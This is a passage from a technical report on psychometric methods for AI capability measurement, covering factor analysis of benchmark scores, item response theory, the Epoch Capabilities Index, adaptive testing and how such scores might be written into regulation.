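A more recent analysis uses benchmarks closer to the ones developers now compete on. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks, taken from the website Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with the software-agent and conversation tests in between.

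The usual way to turn loadings into scores is regression:

η̂ = ΛᵀR⁻¹x.

A model's factor score is the best linear estimate of its position on the factor, given its benchmark scores. With one factor, each benchmark's weight is proportional to λ / (1 − λ²), where λ is the benchmark's loading on the factor. This gives 0.943 / 0.111 = 8.5 for GPQA Diamond and 0.768 / 0.410 = 1.9 for Humanity's Last Exam. A one-unit rise in the standardised GPQA Diamond score would add about four and a half times as much to a model's factor score as the same rise on Humanity's Last Exam.

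The weighting makes statistical sense, since GPQA Diamond is the better indicator of what the ten tests have in common. It could still surprise a regulator, because a benchmark that correlates weakly with the others gets a low weight even if it covers the capability most important to the law. A first principal component would weight the two benchmarks much more equally.

Factor scores are also relative to the models in the table. An average model gets 0, and a score of 2 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 1. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the method to agents' behaviour, describes a score as a model's standing among the other models in the sample. If the analyst restandardised the table after every release, an unchanged model's score could cross a legal cut-off. Maimon and colleagues avoid this by standardising a new model's scores with the original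 averages and standard deviations.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and kept eight. If the first factor explains 70%, an 85% target requires at least one more. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, which the paper calls consistent with one general ability. But parallel analysis of the same table allows up to three components, and the paper's main models use three.

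The choice of rotation also affects whether a general factor appears, because several factors can be replaced by mixtures of themselves without changing the correlations they imply. Maimon and colleagues treated their factors as uncorrelated and looked for sets of tasks that load strongly on each. This makes the factors easier to name, but it can split a general factor into several. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and the positive correlations they found are consistent with a weaker general factor above the three.

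The studies also used different tests and models. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that directly measure next-word prediction, and these formed most of the language-modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests and Haznitrama and colleagues' ten include no such tasks, so that factor could not have appeared in their results. Burnell and colleagues also included models both with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at next-word prediction, which made the two factors more distinct. A table containing only tuned models would not show this difference.

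The *ADELE technical blog*, on a method for evaluating AI, attributes the conflict between three-factor and one-factor results to unmet preconditions for factor analysis. One of these is a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant abilities. This explanation seems right, and it means the number of factors describes a particular set of models and tests, not how many abilities AI models have.

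### Why one large factor may not be enough

This example again uses four benchmarks, two in coding and two in law. Benchmarks in the same field correlate at 0.9, and benchmarks in different fields at 0.6. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.1, or 77.5% of the variance, slightly more than in Haznitrama and colleagues' study. The second component contrasts coding with law, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.7. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both discard that component.

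If scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between a model's coding average and its law average has a standard deviation of about 17 points. If scores are normally distributed, this difference would be more than 17 points from its mean for roughly a third of models. The single score would not show this, but a fit index would. One factor with equal loadings implies a correlation of 0.7 for every pair of benchmarks, and the SRMR is 0.11, above the limit of 0.08.

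With benchmarks sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, Epoch AI's median correlations are 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, which suggests a milder version of this pattern. (One paragraph on Epoch AI's page swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) If these medians were the correlations in a simple bifactor model, the general factor would account for 68% of a typical benchmark's variance, the category for 11% and the benchmark itself for 21%. This estimate is rough because the correlations come from different sets of models, but it suggests that differences between fields explain a modest share of the variance.

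Another analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large principal component and a second that was borderline under parallel analysis. The second, jokingly named after Anthropic's Claude models, separated models good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, from models better at vision and mathematics. This component explains little of the variance, but it might still matter to a regulator worried about autonomous agents.

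Eigenvalues and fit indices cannot detect abilities that the table leaves out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, however, and a combined score from all the new tests correlated with the same average at 0.86. In *AGC-Bench*, the creativity factor still explained 76.8% of the variance after the researchers statistically removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Two sets of tests can therefore each produce a dominant first factor even though the two factors measure different things.

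## Placing models on one ability scale with item response theory

A regulator using factor scores needs a table with few empty cells, and the scores show only how a model compares with the others in that table. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests, avoids the first problem and eases the second. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, so a model that can answer hard questions gets a high ability estimate even if it was never given the easy ones.

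### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Psychologists call a single question an item. The one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model, gives the chance P that a test-taker of ability θ (theta) correctly answers an item of difficulty b:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and to 95% when it is three units above. The chance of success forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability, and a higher difficulty b moves the curve to the right.

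The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which sets how steep the curve is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a = 2, the chance of a correct answer rises from 12% one unit below the difficulty to 88% one unit above it. With a = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so the item gives much less information about which of two models is better.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c, which raises the lower end of the curve:

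P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, c might be 0.25. Even the weakest model then has a 25% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance.

The choice of formula affects how much each correct answer counts. If two models take the same items and get the same number right, the one-parameter formula always gives them the same ability. The two-parameter formula gives more credit for success on items with high discrimination, and the three-parameter formula also allows for lucky guesses. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Two models each answered 83.3% of the questions correctly but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6, on a scale from about −3 to 3. The model with the higher estimate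 had done better on the harder questions, which were also more discriminating.

Estimating extra parameters takes more data, and AI evaluations have few test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that an evaluation may have thousands of questions but only tens or hundreds of distinct models, far fewer than the number of people who sit a large exam. Asking one model the same question again reduces noise but does not add a test-taker. With a few dozen recent models, an adviser would probably do better to use the one- or two-parameter formula, or to fix c at the chance level instead of estimating it. Standard software can also fail on large tables. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports a comparison in which a common IRT package did not converge on four of six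 test suites, each with results for 2,211 models.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose again that model P has taken only test 1, model Q only test 2, and model R both. P scored 60% on test 1, Q scored 50% on test 2, and R scored 80% on test 1 and 40% on test 2. For simplicity, apply the one-parameter formula to whole tests. Solving it for ability minus difficulty gives

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

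R scored 80% on test 1 and 40% on test 2, so its ability is 1.39 units above the difficulty of test 1 and 0.41 units below the difficulty of test 2. Test 2 is therefore 1.79 units harder than test 1. If test 1 has difficulty 0, P's ability is 0.41 and Q's is 1.79, so Q is more able than P despite its lower percentage. The formula predicts that Q would score 86% on test 1 and that P would score 20% on test 2.

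This comparison of P and Q depends on R's scores. If R's developer had trained it on questions resembling test 1, and R would otherwise have scored 60% there, the true difficulty gap between the tests would be 0.81, and Q's lead over P would shrink from 1.39 to 0.41. The two-parameter formula needs at least two shared models of different ability, because one model's scores are not enough to estimate both how much harder a test is and how much steeper its curve is.

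### Where precision comes from

An item helps most when the outcome is uncertain. If a model is almost sure to succeed, watching it succeed adds little. Under the two-parameter formula, the information an item carries about a model's ability is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

This is greatest when ability equals difficulty, where it is a²/4. If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is

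SE = 1 / √ΣI(θ).

If 100 items have discrimination 1 and difficulty equal to the model's ability, each carries information of 0.25, for a total of 25 and a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. If the same items were three units easier, the model would get about 95% of them right, each would carry information of only 0.045, and the standard error would rise to about 0.47. Saturation therefore reduces precision, and it would take about 550 of these easy items to bring the standard error back to 0.2. Items that are three units too hard carry equally little information.

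Guessing also lowers precision. Under the three-parameter formula, an item's information at θ is the squared slope of its curve there, divided by P(1 − P). With a = 1 and c = 0.25, an item matched to the model's ability gives information of 0.15, compared with 0.25 without guessing, so 100 such items give a standard error of 0.26.

These formulas assume that the difficulties and discriminations are known exactly. When they are estimated from the results of only a few dozen models, the true error is larger than the formulas give.

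### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model with C = D should score 50%. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

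The scores alone cannot determine C, D and α. The predictions depend only on the slope α and the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves them unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves them unchanged. Statisticians call these identifiability problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, solves them by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

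The paper's data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A least-squares fit finds the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. On average, the predictions explain 71% of the variance (R²) in actual scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The fit apparently used these same scores, so the index would probably predict new scores somewhat less accurately.

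The errors differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests recognition of places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers see this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. A single capability score therefore tends to understate a model's ability in the field its developer cares about most. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain.

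The 2025 paper also compares its scale with the time horizons that the research organisation METR estimates for models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. The researchers used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then checked it on the rest. R² was 0.85. Using scores from GPQA Diamond alone in place of the capability scale gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but from only about ten models.

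This is better evidence than the fit to the index's own benchmarks, because METR's horizons come from separate measurements. But both quantities rise steeply with release date, which alone would make them correlate. METR's tasks are also mainly about software. The result supports using the index to measure overall progress more than using it to distinguish between two models released in the same month.

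For publication, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

When the index was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. An index value means little until someone converts it back into test results. For example, one Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort with an index value of about 142 and scores of 78% on a mock school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

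### The Bayesian version and its latest values

In late 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The formula is the same, but the new method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the average of a model's plausible capability values as its score, along with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

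The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 points when the prediction is 50%, they should miss by about 4 when it is 95%. During fitting, the method sets the zero by requiring the difficulties to add up to 0, and the unit by requiring the slopes to multiply to 1. It then converts each plausible set of values to the published scale separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define that scale, so their scores have no uncertainty, even though their capabilities are not known exactly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

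Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new method gave a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, changing the method moved scores by only about 1 point on average.

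Such probabilities are more useful to a regulator than two scores, because a legal test has to set how sure the regulator must be. But the 72% figure is correct only if the formula is correct, and it doesn't account for the possibility that a single ability score cannot describe the two models, or that a different choice of benchmarks would reverse their order.

A small technical choice about how to handle perfect scores can noticeably change a model's estimated capability. The new method uses a beta distribution to describe how scores scatter around the prediction. That distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. A model's other scores reduce the effect of this 11-point difference,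 but it probably helps explain the sensitivity that Tim H reported. The models with the most perfect scores are also the ones nearest to any legal cut-off for the most advanced models.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Easy items provide little information about a strong model's ability, so a test can save time by skipping them. An adaptive test starts with an item of medium difficulty and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then gives the item that provides the most information at the estimated ability, updates the estimate, and repeats these steps until the standard error is small enough.

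Li and colleagues built such a system, ATLAS, using answers from more than 3,000 publicly available models on five benchmarks. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying on one kind of question, and gives each model between 30 and 500 items. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, it needed an average of 41 items out of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from the full-set estimates by an average of 0.157.

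That average is larger than expected. ATLAS stopped these tests once the calculated standard error fell to 0.1, and errors of that size would normally average about 0.08. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average difference was 0.064, in line with the calculation. On WinoGrande, the average was again about twice as large as expected. A regulator should therefore check the standard errors of a short test against longer tests before relying on them.

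Li and colleagues also emphasise that 23% to 31% of the models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, though ten places is a small move in a list of over 3,000. Their comparison of two random halves of WinoGrande's questions is more persuasive. Rankings by ability from the two halves correlated at 0.981, compared with 0.943 for rankings by accuracy.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested adaptive item selection on versions of six models saved at successive stages of training. They used results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that targets the same ability. With 50 items per benchmark, predictions based on ordinary accuracy on randomly selected items missed the true rank by 15.2 places on average. Scoring the random items with IRT reduced the average error to 11.1 places, and choosing the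 items adaptively reduced it to 8.8. Adaptive selection had a larger effect on stability, cutting the fluctuation between successive versions by about two-thirds.

Both systems are weakest on models stronger than any before, which are the most important ones to measure under the AI Act. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if no earlier model has solved certain items, the method gives all of them the same maximum difficulty, although some may be far harder than others. An adaptive test will soon give those items to a new, stronger model. Li and colleagues estimated item parameters for ARC, a set of school science questions, from models released before May 2024. When they tested later models, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. A regulator would need to keep adding hard items and re-estimate their difficulty as better models appeared.

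Adaptive tests also give each provider's model a different set of questions. A provider that narrowly misses a cut-off may find this hard to accept, even if the statistics are sound. But using different sets helps keep the questions secret, because fewer models see each one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a question went to fewer than 12% of the models on average.

### Finding faulty questions

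IRT can also reveal questions with wrong official answers. Normally, stronger models are more likely to give the official answer. If they are less likely to give it than weaker models, the answer may be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a statistical test with a fourth parameter, d, which sets the upper end of the curve:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

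The method fits each item twice, once with d = 1, which assumes that very strong models agree with the official answer, and once with d = 0, which assumes that they reject it. It flags the item if the second curve fits better. The analysis covered 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. One flagged item is about business etiquette in Japan, and its official answer is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

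Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, excluding questions with no single best answer. The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to judge the labels by combining the judgements of several strong models, so the method and the check on it both depend on the output of strong models. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found recurring faults, including errors that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the official answer worked nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200, so a regulator without specialists could start with that count.

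The flagged items can also help identify a suspicious model. One reward model (a model trained to grade other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the official answers flagged as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. The first model may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, or its developer may have tuned it to the benchmark. Land and Bikel say they cannot tell which from the responses.

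Adaptive tests avoid many faulty questions automatically, because such questions tend to have low discrimination and so carry little information. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, a test of 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive test of the same length contained 0.01.

### What the scale assumes

The formulas above assume that a single ability explains a model's results on everything from law to chemistry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this assumption is false but adopts it for simplicity, and Epoch AI's own data show signs of a second dimension. Hofmann and colleagues tried one scale for all six of their benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate scale for each. Li and colleagues also fitted each benchmark separately. Their RMSEA values, between 0.04 and 0.07, were within the usual limit of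 0.08, which suggests an acceptable fit for each benchmark but does not show that one scale would fit them all.

A second assumption, local independence, is that among models of equal ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. Questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, and so can questions copied from one benchmark into another. If the 100 matched items in the earlier example were really 50 questions that each appeared twice, the formula would still give a standard error of 0.2, but the true standard error would be 0.28. The Epoch index has a similar weakness, because arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

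An ability estimate also depends on how the evaluators ran the test. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public collections that used different procedures, and found that the ability estimates differed systematically between them.

### Writing a number into law

A law that covered every model with an ECI above 160 would need to specify a fixed version of the index, because the zero and unit of the scale are conventions. Epoch AI fits all its data together and warns that a model's score may shift when results for other models are added. It also says it may revisit the anchors. Its score for GPT-6 Astra had risen from 166 to 169 by 11 November, after the change of method and perhaps some new results.

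New results for an anchor model can change other models' scores. Epoch AI fixes the gap between its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 20 points. If new results raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated capability and brought it a tenth closer to GPT-5's, those 20 points would cover a smaller difference in capability, and so would each point on the scale. Fable 5.2's score would rise from 174 to about 177 without any change in its own results.

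Percentages would be no better. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which looks like a 66% improvement. Adding 100 to every score would make it 1% without changing the predictions. Even the claim that equal gaps represent equal progress depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Someone could replace every θ with e^θ and redraw the curves to match. The predictions and the order of the models would stay the same, but the gaps between the best models would widen. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* proves a guarantee for its version of the two-parameter formula, which likewise covers the order of the models but not the distances between them.

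One solution is to freeze the index. The law, or the guidelines under it, would specify the benchmarks, their difficulties and slopes, and the anchors. The regulator would score each new model against those fixed values, and a provider could calculate its own model's score. But as models improved, they would score near the maximum on the frozen benchmarks, and the standard errors at the top of the scale would increase. The regulator would therefore have to replace the benchmarks regularly and publish a conversion between the old and new scales.

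Alternatively, a rule could name a reference model instead of a number and cover any model that has at least a stated probability of being more capable, provided that the same fit includes both. Shifting or stretching the scale would affect both models equally and leave the result unchanged. This is also closer to the AI Act's wording, since "match or exceed" is a comparison between models. The choice of benchmarks would still affect the result, and the regulator would need lasting access to the reference model to run each new test on it.

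## What the general factor stands for

In tests of human ability, the first principal component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. The figures for AI models are often higher, from about 65% to 90%. This might reflect a general ability, but the AI factor also has possible explanations that don't apply to people. Some models are hundreds of times larger than others, newer ones beat older ones at almost everything, and developers train them on much of the same text.

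The explanation for the general factor affects what a regulator can expect of a model on tasks nobody has tested. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the deep world, a model with high scores in mathematics and coding would probably also be good at an untested kind of legal work, while in the contingent world that would depend on whether its developer had worked on that kind of task.

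### A pattern in a group of models

Factor analysis works on differences between models. The ADeLe Team, which developed a method for rating tasks by the abilities they demand, points out that an ability shared by every model in a table will not appear as a factor, because it produces no differences in scores. An ability that every model lacks will not appear either. For example, all the leading chat models can read English and would fail most benchmarks if they couldn't, but factor analysis of their scores would not reveal this ability. If someone added a hundred models that read only Finnish, reading English could become the largest factor in the table, although the original models had not changed.

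A first component of 75% therefore means that 75% of the variation between these models, on these tests, lies along a single line. It doesn't mean that one mechanism accounts for 75% of a model's performance. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", a regularity in test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes the regularity. One can accept the first and reject the second. Finding a cause would take experiments on the models themselves, such as altering part of a network and seeing which tasks it then does worse on. Kearns recommends such experiments for future work.

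It is also unclear what group the models in a table represent. A psychologist can draw a sample of adults and generalise to other adults. Kearns notes that AI companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of models changes much faster than human abilities do. A factor found in one year's models might therefore not describe the models released the next year.

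### Tests that use the same skills

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose performance depends on 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and a model's score on a test is the sum of its levels on whichever skills the test uses. Test A uses 600 of them, chosen at random, and test B uses 500. On average they share 300. If every skill varies equally from model to model, the correlation between the tests is about

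300 / √(600 × 500) = 0.55.

More generally, if two tests use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the skills, their expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂. The one-factor model also predicts a correlation equal to the product of two numbers, the tests' loadings. Thomson's account therefore produces the same pattern as a general factor with loadings √p₁ and √p₂, and the correlations alone can't show which account is right.

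The small skills in a language model might include parsing a question, following formatting instructions and keeping track of a long text, which many benchmarks require. Haznitrama and colleagues call their single factor strong evidence of a general capability, but they also think it exposes a weakness in current evaluation, because many benchmarks measure the same thing.

Even on Thomson's account, a high factor score means that a model has many of the skills, but the score would be a poor guide to narrow tasks. A task that used only 5% of the skills would have an expected loading of √0.05 = 0.22, so the factor would explain only 5% of the variance between models on that task. Some of the tasks that worry regulators most, such as a particular step in making a weapon, could be this narrow.

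Krakauer also mentions mutualism, a theory in which separate abilities help one another develop. In a child, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Something similar could happen when a model learns from text, though correlations between finished models would not reveal it.

### Model size

The general factor seems to track model size, but not closely enough for a regulator to replace benchmarks with a parameter count. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that one principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and that within each family of models this component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The rate differed between families, however, so compute alone would not correctly rank models from different developers.

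Kearns tested the size explanation on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when researchers selected them. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, following objects as people swap them, and recognising a shape from the code that draws it. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each subtask's score from model size and subtracted the predictions from the scores. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48.

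A rough calculation shows why it didn't fall further. If size explains a share s of the variance on each of two tests, removing its effect changes their correlation from r to

(r − s) / (1 − s).

Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance on the individual subtasks. At the midpoint, 32%, the formula gives (0.64 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.47, close to the published 0.48. Size would have to explain 64% of the variance on a typical subtask to account for the whole correlation. The adjustment lowered the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19, so the first component still captured about half the variance.

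Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is illusory and best explained as a proxy for size. Kearns bases this conclusion on a comparison of factor models that differ in two ways. Some include size as a variable that influences the factors. Some also apply a logistic transformation, which corrects scores for guessing and stretches the differences near the top and bottom of the scale. On a question with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts about 2.7 times as much after the transformation as a rise from 50% to 55%. The table shows how the largest factors divide the variance that the subtasks share.

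| Logistic transformation | Size variable | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |

Kearns emphasises that the dominant factor disappears between the first row and the second. But the third row has almost the same split as the second without any size variable, so the transformation probably caused the change. A version with the size variable and no transformation would help to settle this, but the thesis does not give its split.

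The size variable did not remove the influence of size either, since size still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three factors in the second row. The factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still account for what they share, as it could in Burnell and colleagues' results.

In the thesis's other test, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and used factors from the remaining 18 to predict the highest scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one subtask, on working out a sequence of events. The published significance test appears to treat the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing them subtask by subtask is more sensitive, but the difference is still not significant (p ≈ 0.18).

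Model size is part of the explanation, but it accounted for only 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, and the correlations in Kearns's data remain substantial without it.

### Newer models and shared training

Progress over time can also create correlations, as in the earlier example of one old and one new group of models. Krakauer checked for this by fitting a straight line between release date and score on each of five benchmarks, then analysing how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Removing its effect lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, but every correlation remained positive and the component was still much larger than chance would produce. Progress on a benchmark often follows an S-shaped curve, which a straight line doesn't fully capture, so the true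 figure may be somewhat lower than 77%.

Shared training is harder to rule out. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies models whose developers trained them on material resembling a benchmark's task. One family of models may look better than another because it had more of this practice, even without cheating or leaked answers. The researchers gave every model the same task-relevant training before testing it. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, old and new models then followed the same scaling law, the formula that relates performance to scale. If so, some of the apparent progress of newer models comes from better preparation for the tests, which fits the contingent world.

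Uneven preparation can also weaken the general factor. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that benchmarks often rank models in contradictory orders, even when the benchmarks target similar skills. They gave 61 models identical extra training for each of 24 benchmarks, and the rankings agreed more closely. Rankings change from test to test if some models have trained for one test and some for another, and equal training removes this source of disagreement.

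The correlations between test scores that remain after all models have been equally prepared for the tests are better evidence of a real shared ability than the raw correlations, although model size could still explain part of them. A regulator could run this check only on models it can train further.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers all built larger versions of the same kind of model, then fell when they began to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, arrived in the last period.

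Four models are far too few to support the final figure of 64%. Krakauer ran a parallel analysis on shuffled scores for seven models and four benchmarks, and the first component reached 64% one time in twenty. It would do so more often with four models. The 64% is therefore compatible with either a strong general factor or none.

The earlier decline has slightly better support. With a fifth benchmark added, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the first of the three periods and 77% in the second. Both figures are well above chance, and release dates within a six-month period are too close together to explain the 77%. Krakauer attributes the drop to differences in how developers built their models, but reasoning models can't have caused it because they arrived later. Saturation may have contributed, because the average score rose from 59% to 80%. With only seven models in each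 period, one or two unusual ones could also change the figure a lot.

Krakauer also looked for stable trade-offs between abilities by subtracting each period's first component. Four of the six pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated in both periods. The subtraction itself tends to produce negative correlations, as an earlier example showed, so this is weak evidence of trade-offs. In Haznitrama and colleagues' table of 156 models, one factor still accounted for 75% of the variance in 2026. The table mixes models of different ages, which raises that figure, but the result doesn't suggest that the general factor has collapsed.

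### Evidence for further dimensions

The five models with the highest values of "Claudiness", the borderline second component in Epoch AI's data, were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on software agents, and its models were good at those tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this a bit of evidence for the contingent world. GPT-6 Astra's lead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1's in software look like the same pattern in stronger models.

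A single scale is much harder to defend when people are scored alongside models. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do well on GPQA and struggle with ARC-AGI, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. In 2026, researchers included groups of people as test-takers and extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four axes: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis did.

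The particular axes are less certain. Only 6% of the cells had scores, and repeated runs of the analysis found different axes until the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis and that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The older question-answering tests may also form an axis partly because nobody runs them on new models. The result is good evidence that one axis is too few for people and models together, but weaker evidence for exactly these four.

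The number of useful dimensions also depends on the purpose. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses three dimensions in its main models, but models with two, or with more than three, did better in some of its prediction tests.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found two dimensions within a single field. They gave 1,040 planning problems to 11 openly available models, under up to three conditions that allowed different amounts of reasoning. They then compared two ways of combining abilities θ₁ and θ₂. In a compensatory model, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

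P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d).

In a non-compensatory model, success requires both:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a model has abilities θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1, and all the difficulties are 0. The compensatory formula gives it an 88% chance of success, and the non-compensatory formula gives it 26%. The two-dimensional non-compensatory formula had the best balance of fit and simplicity, while the compensatory one predicted answers hardly better than a formula with a single ability.

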